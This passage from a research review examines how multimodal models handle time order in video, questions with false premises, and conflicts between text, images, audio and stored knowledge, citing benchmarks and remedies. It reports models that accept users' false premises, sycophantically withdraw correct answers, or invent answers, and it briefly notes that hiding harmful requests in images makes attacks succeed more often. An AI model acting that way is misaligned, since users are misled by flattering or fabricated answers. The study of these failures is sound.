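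The frame-by-frame encoders fail partly because the method discards frame order. Reversing a clip gives the encoder the same pictures in a different order, so it produces the same set of features, and the classifier pools them without regard to position. DINOv2, an image encoder, scored 50.0%. A language model receives the features in sequence and could in principle work out the clip's direction, but two Qwen models remained at about 49% after fine-tuning on the same training videos.

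A good video encoder was not enough either. InternVideo2 supported 81.1% accuracy when the classifier read its features directly, but a complete model from the same family scored 50.0%, even after training on the task. The main cause seems to be the connector between encoder and language model. The complete model used a Q-Former, which condenses the features into a fixed number of learned summaries. Han and colleagues replaced it with simpler connectors that average neighboring features, either across time or only within each time step:

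| Connector | 256 tokens per video | 1,024 tokens per video |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | near chance | near chance |
| Averages across time | 78.8% | 91.8% |
| Averages only within each time step | 92.0% | 95.1% |

With 256 tokens, keeping the time steps apart was worth 13 points, at the price of some spatial detail.

Training an encoder to match videos with text also seems to make the direction of time harder to recover from its final layer. After that stage, the classifier's accuracy on InternVideo2's final layer fell from 81.1% to 49.5%, although the middle layers still carried the information. The captions may be the cause, since many of them fit a clip equally well whether it is played forward or backward.

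*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares five encoders by the similarity between their features for a clip and for the same clip reversed, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. On one set of everyday actions, the similarity was 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting features of a video, and 0.85 for VideoPrism, used as a contrastive baseline. The encoders ranked in the same order on a second set of videos, except that V-JEPA 1 and V-JEPA 2, which were almost tied, swapped places.

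### Training models to use order

Han and colleagues combined a version of the InternVideo2 encoder from before its text-matching stage, a connector that keeps time steps separate, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model. With ordinary training data, this model scored 50.7% on playback direction. The architecture made the skill learnable, but the model reached 98.1%, well above the human score, only after forward and reversed clips were added to its training data.

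Some of the added clips came from Moments in Time, the collection that also supplied the test clips. That cannot explain most of the gain, because the version with 95.1% accuracy in the table above was trained only on clips from another collection.

The ability to spot reversed playback only partly transferred to other tasks. Accuracy rose by up to 6.0 points on questions about direction in VITATECS, another temporal benchmark, but by at most 1.3 points on TVBench. A model can therefore become nearly perfect at spotting reversed playback and still have trouble with the order of events. One limitation was that the 16 frames sampled from each video sometimes missed the decisive moment.

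*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) introduces ArrowRL, which instead uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for interpreting a clip and its reversal differently. The largest gains were over 20% on the paper's own benchmark, AoTBench, and over 10% on standard video questions. The reward suits only questions whose answers change when the clip is reversed. A door's color, for example, is the same in both clips, so rewarding different answers about it would teach the model to get one of them wrong.

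## Questions and prompts that contradict the picture

The question "What color is the ball?" assumes there is a ball. If the photograph shows a dog on a surfboard and no ball, every color is wrong, yet many models name one. A sharp picture does not prevent this error, because the false assumption is in the question.

### Three types of conflict

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, define a modality conflict between an image $V$ and a text $T$ as

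$$\text{Info}(V) \neq \text{Info}(T)$$

Taken literally, this covers nearly every question, since a picture always holds information that the text lacks. Their three types are more exact:

- In an object conflict, the text mentions something that is not in the picture. The question is about a cat, and the picture shows only a dog.
- In an attribute conflict, the object is there but has a different property. The text describes a red apple, and the apple in the picture is green.
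- In a relation conflict, the objects are there but stand in a different relation. The text puts the cat on the table, and the picture shows it on the floor.

The formula for object conflicts, $\text{Obj}(T) \not\subseteq \text{Obj}(V)$, is still a little too broad, because it includes any question that mentions an object missing from the picture. "Is there a cat in the picture?" mentions a cat without assuming there is one, so "no" is a complete answer. The difficulty arises when a question has a false premise, meaning that it takes a false claim for granted. A picture can also contradict what a model learned in training, as a picture of a blue banana does, but then the question itself may have no false premise.

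### What a correct answer looks like

The only useful reply to the question about the missing ball is to correct its premise. Other questions can be answered despite a false premise. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark of questions that fit their pictures badly, includes yes/no questions of this kind. An example would be "Is this a bridge, given that it opened in 1800?", asked about a bridge that opened much later. The answer is yes, whether or not the reply also corrects the date.

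Sometimes a model should decline to answer a question. One test question from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asks what is growing inside a shed. GPT-4o replied that it could not tell from the image, which seems no worse than the reference answer that the image shows nothing growing there.

The best reply depends on the task. Suppose a user calls a pickup truck a sedan and asks which way it is facing. "Left" is enough for someone trying to find the vehicle in a crowded photo. In an insurance report, that reply would leave the error uncorrected, so the model should say that the vehicle is a pickup truck facing left.

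In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such corrections. They explicitly do not count an answer without a correction as an error. Each of their 1,080 conversations about an image has three questions that describe an object correctly, then seven that repeat one false description. On average, the 20 models tested corrected a false identity 56% of the time, a false attribute 41% and a false location 15%. For example, if a user asks whether the gray bicycle on the right has drop handlebars, and the only gray bicycle is on the left, most models answer about the handlebars without correcting the location. When the description was correct, the models made needless corrections only about 1% of the time.

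Correction rates differ greatly between models, and newer models do not always have higher ones:

| Model | False premises corrected |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 8% |

These results do not rank the models by how well they see. GPT-5 may have noticed the errors but answered the question without correcting them. A cap on output length may also have cut off some of its replies, since hidden reasoning can use up the limit. In half of the 20 models, the correction rate fell by more than five points between the first false question and the last. This could reflect growing deference, but the models may also have avoided repeating a correction, as people tend to do after correcting a friend once.

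### A dataset of false premises

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built a dataset, MMMC, in which the expected reply always corrects a false premise in the question. They took images and questions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations, and had GPT-4o-mini replace an object, attribute or relation in each question with a false one. For object conflicts, the prompt listed the objects in the image so that the model would avoid them. A language model then wrote the reference answers without seeing the images, so it could not misread them. It was given the original question and answer and told that the new premise was false. After human annotators checked the results, 20,000 items remained, 18,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

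An answer counts as a hallucination if it treats the missing object, attribute or relation as real. The team compared three remedies:

- A prompt asked the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions before answering.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the reference answers, using 10,000 examples.
- Reinforcement learning let the model write its own answers to 1,000 questions. It received a reward of +1 if a language model judged the answer to mean the same as the reference, and −1 otherwise.

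These are the hallucination rates, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge:

| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 60.1% | – | – |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 93.3% | 87.0% | 59.4% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 69.7% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 46.6% | 62.1% | 26.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.4% | 40.1% | 28.6% | 23.5% |

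Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate for every model trained with it. Llama-3.3-70B both supplied the rewards and acted as the judge, but the rates were similar or lower when GPT-4o was the judge. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned only to score well with Llama-3.3-70B.

The prompt worsened the smallest model's measured results. When asked without the prompt what was behind a nonexistent blue trolley, Qwen2-VL-2B repeated part of the question and added some coordinates. With the prompt, it described a bus behind the trolley, which is a clear hallucination. But the earlier reply hardly answers the question, so some of the model's apparent robustness without the prompt may have come from not answering.

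The figure for InstructBLIP after reinforcement learning is also misleading, because training collapsed and the model began to repeat sentences such as "This photo does not show any fish" until it reached the length limit. Such output can be counted as free of hallucination. The judge's average quality score for the model fell from 1.81 to 1.01 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the hallucination rate varied widely between training runs.

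Relation conflicts were the hardest type for most models. GPT-4o hallucinated on 51% of object conflicts, 70% of attribute conflicts and 80% of relation conflicts. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's hallucination rate from 45% to 16% on object conflicts, but only from 71% to 44% on relation conflicts. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that models were least likely to correct false locations. Neither result shows whether models fail to detect a wrong relation or detect it but treat it as too minor to mention.

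A larger problem is that every test question has a false premise. A model that replied "the image does not contain that" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested the trained models on nine general benchmarks, where Qwen2-VL-7B changed little and InstructBLIP lost up to three quarters of its score. But several of those benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model has no way to deny the premise. Later work has used a better check, which is to ask ordinary questions about the same images.

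### The interaction tests in Trust-videoLLMs

The multimodal interaction score in Trust-videoLLMs combines three tests, of which only the one with misleading prompts involves false claims about a video.

In the sentiment test, a model judges whether a sentence shown with a video is positive or negative. Wang and colleagues took 100 sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and generated videos whose mood matched the sentence, opposed it or was neutral. A gloomy video doesn't contradict a cheerful sentence, and the correct answer depends only on the sentence.

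| Model | Matching video | Opposed video | Neutral video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Video-ChatGPT-7B | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 82% | 75% | 77% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 77% | 56% | 68% |
| LiveCC-7B | 84% | 50% | 83% |

For 18 of the 22 models with printed results, switching from a matching video to a conflicting one changed accuracy by four points or less. Video-ChatGPT does well on this test although it is among the worst at understanding videos, because a video can't do much to distract a model that gets little information from it.

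To roughly estimate how strongly the video influenced the other models, suppose each one copies the video's mood for a share $f$ of the sentences and otherwise judges the text with accuracy $a$. Its accuracy is then $f + (1-f)a$ with matching videos and $(1-f)a$ with opposed ones, so $f$ is the difference between the two. For LLaVA-Video-7B, $f$ is 21% and $a$ is 71%, close to its actual accuracy of 68% with neutral videos. It was therefore already weak at judging the sentences, and the opposed videos lowered its accuracy further.

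The misleading-prompt test pairs 100 YouTube videos of accidents, sports, cooking and other scenes with prompts that misdescribe them. DeepSeek judged whether each reply was faithful to the video. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.6%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 67.6%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 55.9% and LLaVA-Video-7B 18.8%. Most of the small open models scored below 10%, and Oryx-34B and ShareGPT4Video-8B scored zero. Wang and colleagues report no results for the same videos with neutral prompts, so a low score may mean the prompt misled the model or the model would have misdescribed the video anyway.

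The third test adds spelling mistakes, grammatical errors or stray symbols to questions from MVBench. These errors are noise rather than conflict, because a misspelled question makes no false claim. They also had no consistent effect. Of the 20 models in the printed table, ten did better on average with the errors, nine did worse and one stayed the same, for a mean change of +0.2 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

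The samples were small. The accuracies are not all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 questions. Most models' figures fit a sample of 95 questions, but those for the four large open models fit a sample of only 35. LLaVA-Video-72B's rise from 45.7% to 57.1% would then mean four more correct answers. The written discussion describes this rise as a drop of 11.4%.

When all three of a model's results are reported, its combined score usually fits a simple average of them. Claude 4 Sonnet's results average 73.1, but its reported total is 63.7, which ranks it fourth. A total of 73.1 would rank it first.

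### Weak vision or deference?

A model that describes a ball that isn't in the image may have failed to detect its absence, or may have detected it and accepted the question's false premise anyway. *CAER* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with an expanded version of MMMC that pairs each image with an ordinary question and a conflict question. It defines the presupposition-induced failure rate as the share of all images for which a model answers the ordinary question correctly but accepts the false premise in the conflict question.

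InternVL3-8B answered 69.7% of the ordinary questions correctly. Its presupposition-induced failure rate, the share of all images on which it answered the ordinary question correctly but accepted the false premise, was 52.25%. The model therefore accepted the false premise on 75% (52.25/69.7) of the images whose ordinary question it could answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that weak vision is not the main cause of these failures.

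This does not follow from the 75% alone. If weak vision were the main cause, a model should accept false premises more often on images where it also gets the ordinary question wrong. The published rates are enough to work this out:

| Model | Accepted the false premise, ordinary answer right | Accepted the false premise, ordinary answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 75% | 72% |
| LLaVA-OV2-8B | 70% | 67% |
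| LLaVA-OV1.5-8B | 58% | 57% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 37% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33% | 36% |

The two columns are nearly the same, so a model's ability to answer an ordinary question about an image barely predicts whether it will accept a false premise about that image. This supports Liu and colleagues, although the two questions may concern different details. For example, a model that correctly names the color of a dog may still not have checked for a ball.

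Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, avoid this difficulty by asking about the same object in two ways. For each of 258 photographs they chose an object that is present and a similar-looking one that is absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The accuracies are averages over ten models:

| Question | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, about the real object | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
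| Direct, about the look-alike | Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| False premise, ordinary absent object | Is the television in the upper or lower half? | 72.8% |
| False premise, look-alike | Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | 43.5% |

Vision plays a part, because the models wrongly reported the look-alike 22% of the time even when asked directly. But the false premise lowered accuracy by another 34 points on the same objects. If the two weaknesses acted independently, accuracy on the last question would have been higher, at about 57% (0.778 × 0.728), so each seems to make the other worse.

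The effect of reasoning is even harder to attribute to poor vision. In five models tested with and without explicit reasoning, reasoning slightly raised accuracy on direct questions about the look-alike, from 79% to 81%, but lowered it on the false-premise version from 61% to 40%. In one trace, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the image had no license plate, added "I have to answer the question", and used a nearby sign in place of the plate. This error seems to come less from flattery than from treating every question as answerable.

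Some of these errors may not be errors. If a person asks where the magazine is, they probably mean the newspaper, and a helpful assistant might say "the newspaper is in the lower half". How the benchmark treats such replies considerably affects the scores. Seed-2.0-Lite often corrected the premise and then gave a location anyway. Its accuracy on the last type of question was 68.6% with one judge and 54.3% with a stricter one.

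Evidence from inside the models also suggests that their errors don't come from weak vision. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) found that models encode what the image shows about equally well whether or not they report it. In their tests, however, the image conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, not with a user's claim.

These results don't show that models defer to the user in particular. Ma and colleagues point out that a missing correction can also mean that the model is being cooperative or has failed to notice the mistake. Research on sycophancy tests deference more directly. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) defines sycophancy as abandoning a correct output for one the user appears to prefer. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) measures whether video models withdraw a correct answer when the user merely expresses doubt. A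 model that does so clearly saw enough to answer correctly. *PENDULUM* (2025) gives an example of two models adopting a user's wrong hint about the number of players in a picture. The false-premise results fit a broader tendency to trust the question, of which deference is probably only one part.

### Routing questions by the evidence

If models often have the visual evidence but do not use it, a separate component could check the question first. Liu and colleagues built one, called CAER, which leaves the vision-language model itself unchanged. It works in these steps:

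1. The unchanged model turns the image into visual tokens $V$ and the question into word embeddings $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$.
2. A cross-attention layer lets each word draw on related parts of the image. A selector then gives each word a weight $a_i$ for how likely it is to belong to a doubtful claim. In "What is behind the blue trolley?", the words "blue trolley" should get most of the weight.
3. The weighted words form a single query, $q = \text{LayerNorm}(\sum_i a_i Q_i)$, where LayerNorm rescales the result.
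4. The query retrieves the matching visual evidence, $e = \text{CrossAttn}(q, V)$.
5. A small network compares $q$ with $e$, together with summaries of the whole question and image, and outputs the probability of a conflict.
6. If the probability is at least 0.5, CAER inserts eight learned embeddings between the image and the question that steer the model toward correcting the premise. Otherwise it inserts eight that steer it toward answering normally.

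Liu and colleagues train the first five steps, the router, on questions with known labels, and then train the two sets of inserted embeddings separately. They compared CAER with the checking prompt from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the model. Averaged over the six models, the results on MMMC were:

| Method | False premises corrected | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
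|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 41.7% | 68.2% |
| Checking prompt | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| LoRA | 86.4% | 62.0% |
| CAER | 81.6% | 56.2% |

CAER nearly doubles the rate of correction, but LoRA does better in both columns. LoRA, however, trains roughly seven times as many parameters and takes seven to eight times as long. The checking prompt takes almost no extra compute and raised LLaVA-OV1.5-8B's correction rate from 24.6% to 68.1%. It cannot have improved the model's vision, so in many cases the necessary evidence must already have been available to the model.

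CAER lowered all six models' scores on ordinary questions, by 5 to 18 points. Liu and colleagues call this loss slight and blame it mainly on faulty labels, but the router is a likely cause. With CAER, every model corrects 81% to 83% of false premises, up from original rates of 18% to 63%, which suggests that the router sets the limit. In a separate test of the router's training, it seems to have classified about 82% of ordinary questions correctly, so nearly a fifth would go to the part of the system that tells users they are mistaken.

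Whether CAER helps overall depends on how often users ask questions with a false premise. For InternVL3-8B, CAER gains 60.1 points on these conflict questions and loses 11.5 on ordinary ones, so it helps overall if more than about 16% of questions have a false premise. For Qwen3.5-9B, it gains 18.8 points and loses 18.5, so the break-even point is close to 50%, which few applications are likely to reach.

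In a second dataset, AgriConflict, the models judge whether a statement about an agricultural photograph is true. CAER raised LLaVA-OV1.5-8B's accuracy on false statements from 52.8% to 86.8%, but lowered it on true ones from 88.3% to 53.8%. Averaged over all six models and both kinds of statement, CAER raised accuracy from 71.3% to 71.8%, while LoRA reached 80.3%. CAER mostly made the models more likely to judge any statement false, rather than better at telling true statements from false ones.

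## Choosing between text, images and stored knowledge

Besides asking a question with a false premise, a user can create a conflict by attaching a document that contradicts a photograph or what the model learned in training. The model then has to favor one source, and the form of the evidence can affect which one it favors.

### What consistency requires

Suppose a model has learned that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and a user gives it a passage that says she was born in Kraków. The user can paste the passage as text or attach a picture of it. Because the words are the same, a consistent model should give the same answer both times, whether that is Warsaw or Kraków. A model is inconsistent if it answers "Warsaw" when given the text but "Kraków" when given the picture.

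A model can be consistent without accepting whatever the user supplies. If a passage says Curie came from Kraków, the model should answer "Kraków" when asked what the passage says, but "Warsaw" when asked where she came from. Sometimes the passage is correct and the model's knowledge is out of date, as when a company has a new chief executive. Form can also be a legitimate clue, since a scan of a birth certificate deserves more trust than a typed claim about one. Consistency between text and images is required only when the image adds nothing to the words.

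Models often answer the same question differently depending on whether it appears as text or as an image, even when the two don't conflict. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same questions presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, counting only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 71.3% and Phi-4 14.9%. Most models were more accurate with text.

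Weak models look inconsistent partly because they guess. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would give the same answer in all three forms only 6% of the time, close to the lowest score in the study, 6.6%. Guessing is a poor explanation for the inconsistency of GPT-5-mini, which failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it could solve in another.

### One source against stored knowledge

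Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models on cases like the Curie example. They created each conflict in three steps:

1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question five times without any passage, and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. This answer stood for the model's stored knowledge.
2. They chose a passage that supported a different answer. If the model's answer was true, the passage was false, and the other way round.
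3. They supplied the passage either as text or as a plain picture of the same text, and asked the question three times. The model counted as following the passage only if all three answers did.

The passages came from two datasets. ConflictQA uses new passages that a language model wrote to support the rival answer, while NQ-Swap takes real passages and replaces only the answer.

Lee and colleagues published the differences between image and text in two forms, from which one can work out how often each model followed the passage:

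| Model | ConflictQA, text | ConflictQA, image | NQ-Swap, text | NQ-Swap, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 85% | 87% | 51% | 66% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93% | 77% | 57% | 28% |

On both ConflictQA and NQ-Swap, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text. This is weak evidence of a general preference, because a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 13 tosses about 13% of the time. The median difference was also small, at 2.7 points on ConflictQA and 4.6 on NQ-Swap.

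The result for Claude is much stronger. A difference of 32 points across 1,198 ConflictQA questions is far beyond sampling error. Claude rejected most of the contradicting passages as text but accepted most of them as pictures. One possible reason is that developers mainly use text to train commercial models to reject false claims, and this training carries over poorly to images. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but they found a similar weakness in three open models, where putting harmful requests into images made attacks succeed more often.

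A model's preference for text or images seems to depend more on how software prepares the images than on whether the model misreads them. Three open models transcribed the pictures almost perfectly, including LLaVA, which favored text, and Qwen2.5-VL, which favored images, so misreading is unlikely to be the main cause. When Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL process images in LLaVA's way, as small tiles plus a reduced overview, its preference on NQ-Swap switched from images to text and became about as strong as LLaVA's. But the tiles may also have made the passages harder to read. Giving LLaVA images resized in Qwen's way barely changed its preference.

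### Two sources that contradict each other

In a second test, the text and the picture supported two different wrong answers, and the model's stored knowledge was right. In the Curie example, the text might say Kraków and the picture Łódź. Lee and colleagues used each passage in both forms and tried both orders. They measured preference with a gap

$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}$$

where $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the shares of answers that followed the image and the text. A gap of 100 means that the model never followed the text, −100 that it never followed the image, and 0 that it followed both equally often.

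| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, image first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | −19 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38 | 79 | −56 | 11 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | 59 | −47 | 22 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −31 | −43 |

The order of the image and text strongly affected which source some models followed. When InternVL3-8B received the image first on ConflictQA, it chose the text in about 97% of the answers that followed either source. When it received the text first, it chose the image in about 79%. Changing the order reversed the overall preference of eight models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. The published tables give opposite signs for two models, so each count could be one higher.

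Seven of the eight models that reversed their preference on ConflictQA when the order of the sources changed, and five of the six on NQ-Swap, favored whichever source came second. Lee and colleagues call the choice essentially arbitrary, but this is a consistent pattern. The LLaVA models were hardly affected by order and favored the text throughout. Their preference is stable, but they are not robust, because they give the same words less weight when those words appear in an image.

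The gaps were mostly larger on ConflictQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that form matters more when the two passages differ more in content. About 98% of the passage pairs in NQ-Swap are identical apart from the answer, compared with none in ConflictQA.

### When a system retrieves its evidence

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Lee and colleagues describe unstable preferences as harmful to such systems, but their own experiment found a benefit from mixing text and images. For each of 170 questions, they placed one passage containing the answer among nine irrelevant text passages. Models often overlook material in the middle of a long input. Showing the useful passage as an image reduced this problem and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points on a measure of word overlap with the reference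 answer.

A single picture among nine texts probably just stands out. Another test supports this explanation: coloring a whole page changed preferences only slightly, while highlighting the answer on the page changed them a lot. A false passage could cause harm by standing out in the same way, but the retrieval experiment contained no false passages. It also did not place a useful text among nine pictures, which would show whether the image form or the contrast causes the effect.

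### Why earlier work found a bias toward text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models have "blind faith in text". They tested ten models on photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most of these images, GPT-4o wrote one description that led to the right answer and another that led to a wrong one. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. These are results for photographs with false descriptions, where the last column gives the text's share of the answers that followed either source:

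| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false text | Preference for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The two studies' results for individual models agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, LLaVA models favored text and Claude favored the image. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the evidence each study used. In the earlier study, models had to interpret a photograph or a chart, while the false text stated an answer directly, so the text was usually easier to use. Lee and colleagues removed this advantage by putting the same sentences in the image.

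Stored knowledge cannot tell a model the color of a car in a particular photograph, so on that question the photograph can conflict only with the text. By contrast, the image preference that Lee and colleagues report comes mainly from tests in which the model saw one source at a time, either an image or a text, and that source conflicted with what it already knew.

Findings on the effect of order are so far inconsistent. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 favored text more when the text came first, but most of the order-sensitive models in the later study favored the second source.

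Deng and colleagues suggest that text bias arises because models train on far more text than image-text data. They prove that an upper bound on a model's error with image-text data rises with the share of text-only data, but this bound does not determine which source the model will favor. Their explanation also does not easily account for the Qwen models, which are built on language models too but favor images in several tests.

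### Uncertainty about each source

A model's confidence in each source explains part of the variation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, made pictures of colored shapes harder to interpret by adding clutter or hiding part of the target. They separately made the conflicting text harder, for instance by replacing "blue" with a reference to a butterfly's wings. They then measured a model's uncertainty as the entropy of its answer when it had only the text ($H_t$) or only the picture ($H_v$), and compared the two:

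$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

If $H_t$ is 0.3 and $H_v$ is 0.9, $\Delta H$ is −1, so the model is more certain about the text. In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as $\Delta H$ rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value of $\Delta H$ at which they followed each source half the time. In this example, a model with a balance point of −0.5 would usually follow the text, while one with a balance point of −1.5 would usually follow the image. The Qwen models had balance points below zero, which indicates a preference for images, and the LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

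The balance point measures a model's preference separately from its ability. Qwen2-VL followed pictures more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but only because more of the pictures were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images once the difference in uncertainty was taken into account. Near the balance point, the favored answer also switched more often between the network's layers.

This account does not explain the order effects, because swapping two sources does not change how certain a model is about each one alone. It also concerns confidence rather than reliability, so a model that confidently misreads a picture may follow its misreading.

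A blurred image can therefore do much more damage when a text contradicts it. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, measured this in Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Blur | Accuracy, image only | Followed image against text | Followed text against image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Mild | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Medium | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Strong | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

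Medium blur lowered the model's score by 8 points when it had only the image, but by 33 points when it also had conflicting text. An ordinary corruption test, which includes no conflicting text, would miss most of the 33-point drop.

### Pictures that contradict stored knowledge

A picture can override a model's stored knowledge even when the question asks for that knowledge. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (*Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, 2026) gave five models pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color the object usually is. The models were right at least 91% of the time when the objects had their normal colors, but accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7% on the recolored pictures, because the models often named the color in the picture.

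Models also make the opposite error, calling a blue banana yellow. But the ten models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues examined chose the visible color over the usual one in 58% to 96% of cases. In both studies, pictures strongly influenced the answers, and the wording of the question determined whether that influence was a mistake.

Lietzow and colleagues traced the use of stored knowledge to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which tokens it draws information from. Disabling between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads changed 68% to 96% of correct answers about an object's usual color, but at most 7.5% of correct answers about its visible color. They conclude that vision is the default and that using stored knowledge takes an extra step. They acknowledge that the heads may partly encode the request for the usual color rather than resolve the conflict between the picture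 and stored knowledge, because the main experiment compared two questions about the same picture. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found heads with a related role, which promote the answer from whichever source the question asks about.

Attention to image tokens does not reliably predict which source a model will follow. In Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified shifted attention toward the image when the question was about the visible color. In PaliGemma, the heads attended to the image about equally whether or not the question was about the visible color, yet disabling them had just as large an effect.

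More attention to the image can also fail when the image contains the misleading detail. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beach where women play soccer and men play volleyball. A model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the text alone suggests volleyball. When models kept such a wrong answer after receiving the image, they still recognized the correct activity 64% to 93% of the time. But they rejected false pairings, such as women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time. A general tendency to answer "yes" may have lowered the second score, since the right answer to those questions was always "no".

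### Sound against video and text

Models that also process sound often rely more on video than on audio. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested models on videos with mismatched sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT maintained their accuracy on questions about the picture, but their accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1% and 4%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 lost roughly 15% to 25% on both kinds of question. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) found that most models fail to detect when a visible object makes no sound.

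*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that information about the sound can be present in a model's middle layers even though visual information dominates in the deeper layers that produce the answer. Better synchronization of sound and video during training may not fix this. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) found that better synchronization changed which answer VideoLLaMA2 tended to give, but left the model near chance at judging whether sound and video matched.

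Speech can be tested in much the same way as passages and pictures, because a transcript contains the same words as the recording. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, told models to trust a recording and gave them a text that contradicted it. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the contradictory text 16.6% of the time, but only 1.6% of the time when a transcript replaced the recording. GPT-4o did so 23.2% and 0.9% of the time. The models thus gave the same words less weight as speech than as text, whereas words in a picture often received more weight than the same words in text. Making the models transcribe the recording first did not help, so mishearing is probably not the main cause.

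### Remedies

Lee and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first was a prompt to consider the text and the image jointly. The second was supervised fine-tuning on conflicting evidence. The third, direct preference optimization, trained the model to prefer a true answer over one from a misleading image. The fourth, steering, added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward the text. The table shows the gap on ConflictQA before and after each remedy; the ideal gap is zero. The starting values differ because the test sets and software differed.

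| Remedy | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −69 → −18 | 74 → 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −69 → −67 | 74 → 52 |
| Preference optimization | −69 → −88 | 68 → 66 |
| Steering, strongest setting | −39 → −87 | 78 → 60 |

Lee and colleagues judge fine-tuning the most effective, although the prompt brought this model, the only one they fine-tuned, closer to balance in both orders. They object to the prompt because it made GPT-5.4 less balanced, raising its gap from 2 to 71 with the image first and from 63 to 80 with the text first. They did not test fine-tuning on GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning is more dependable.

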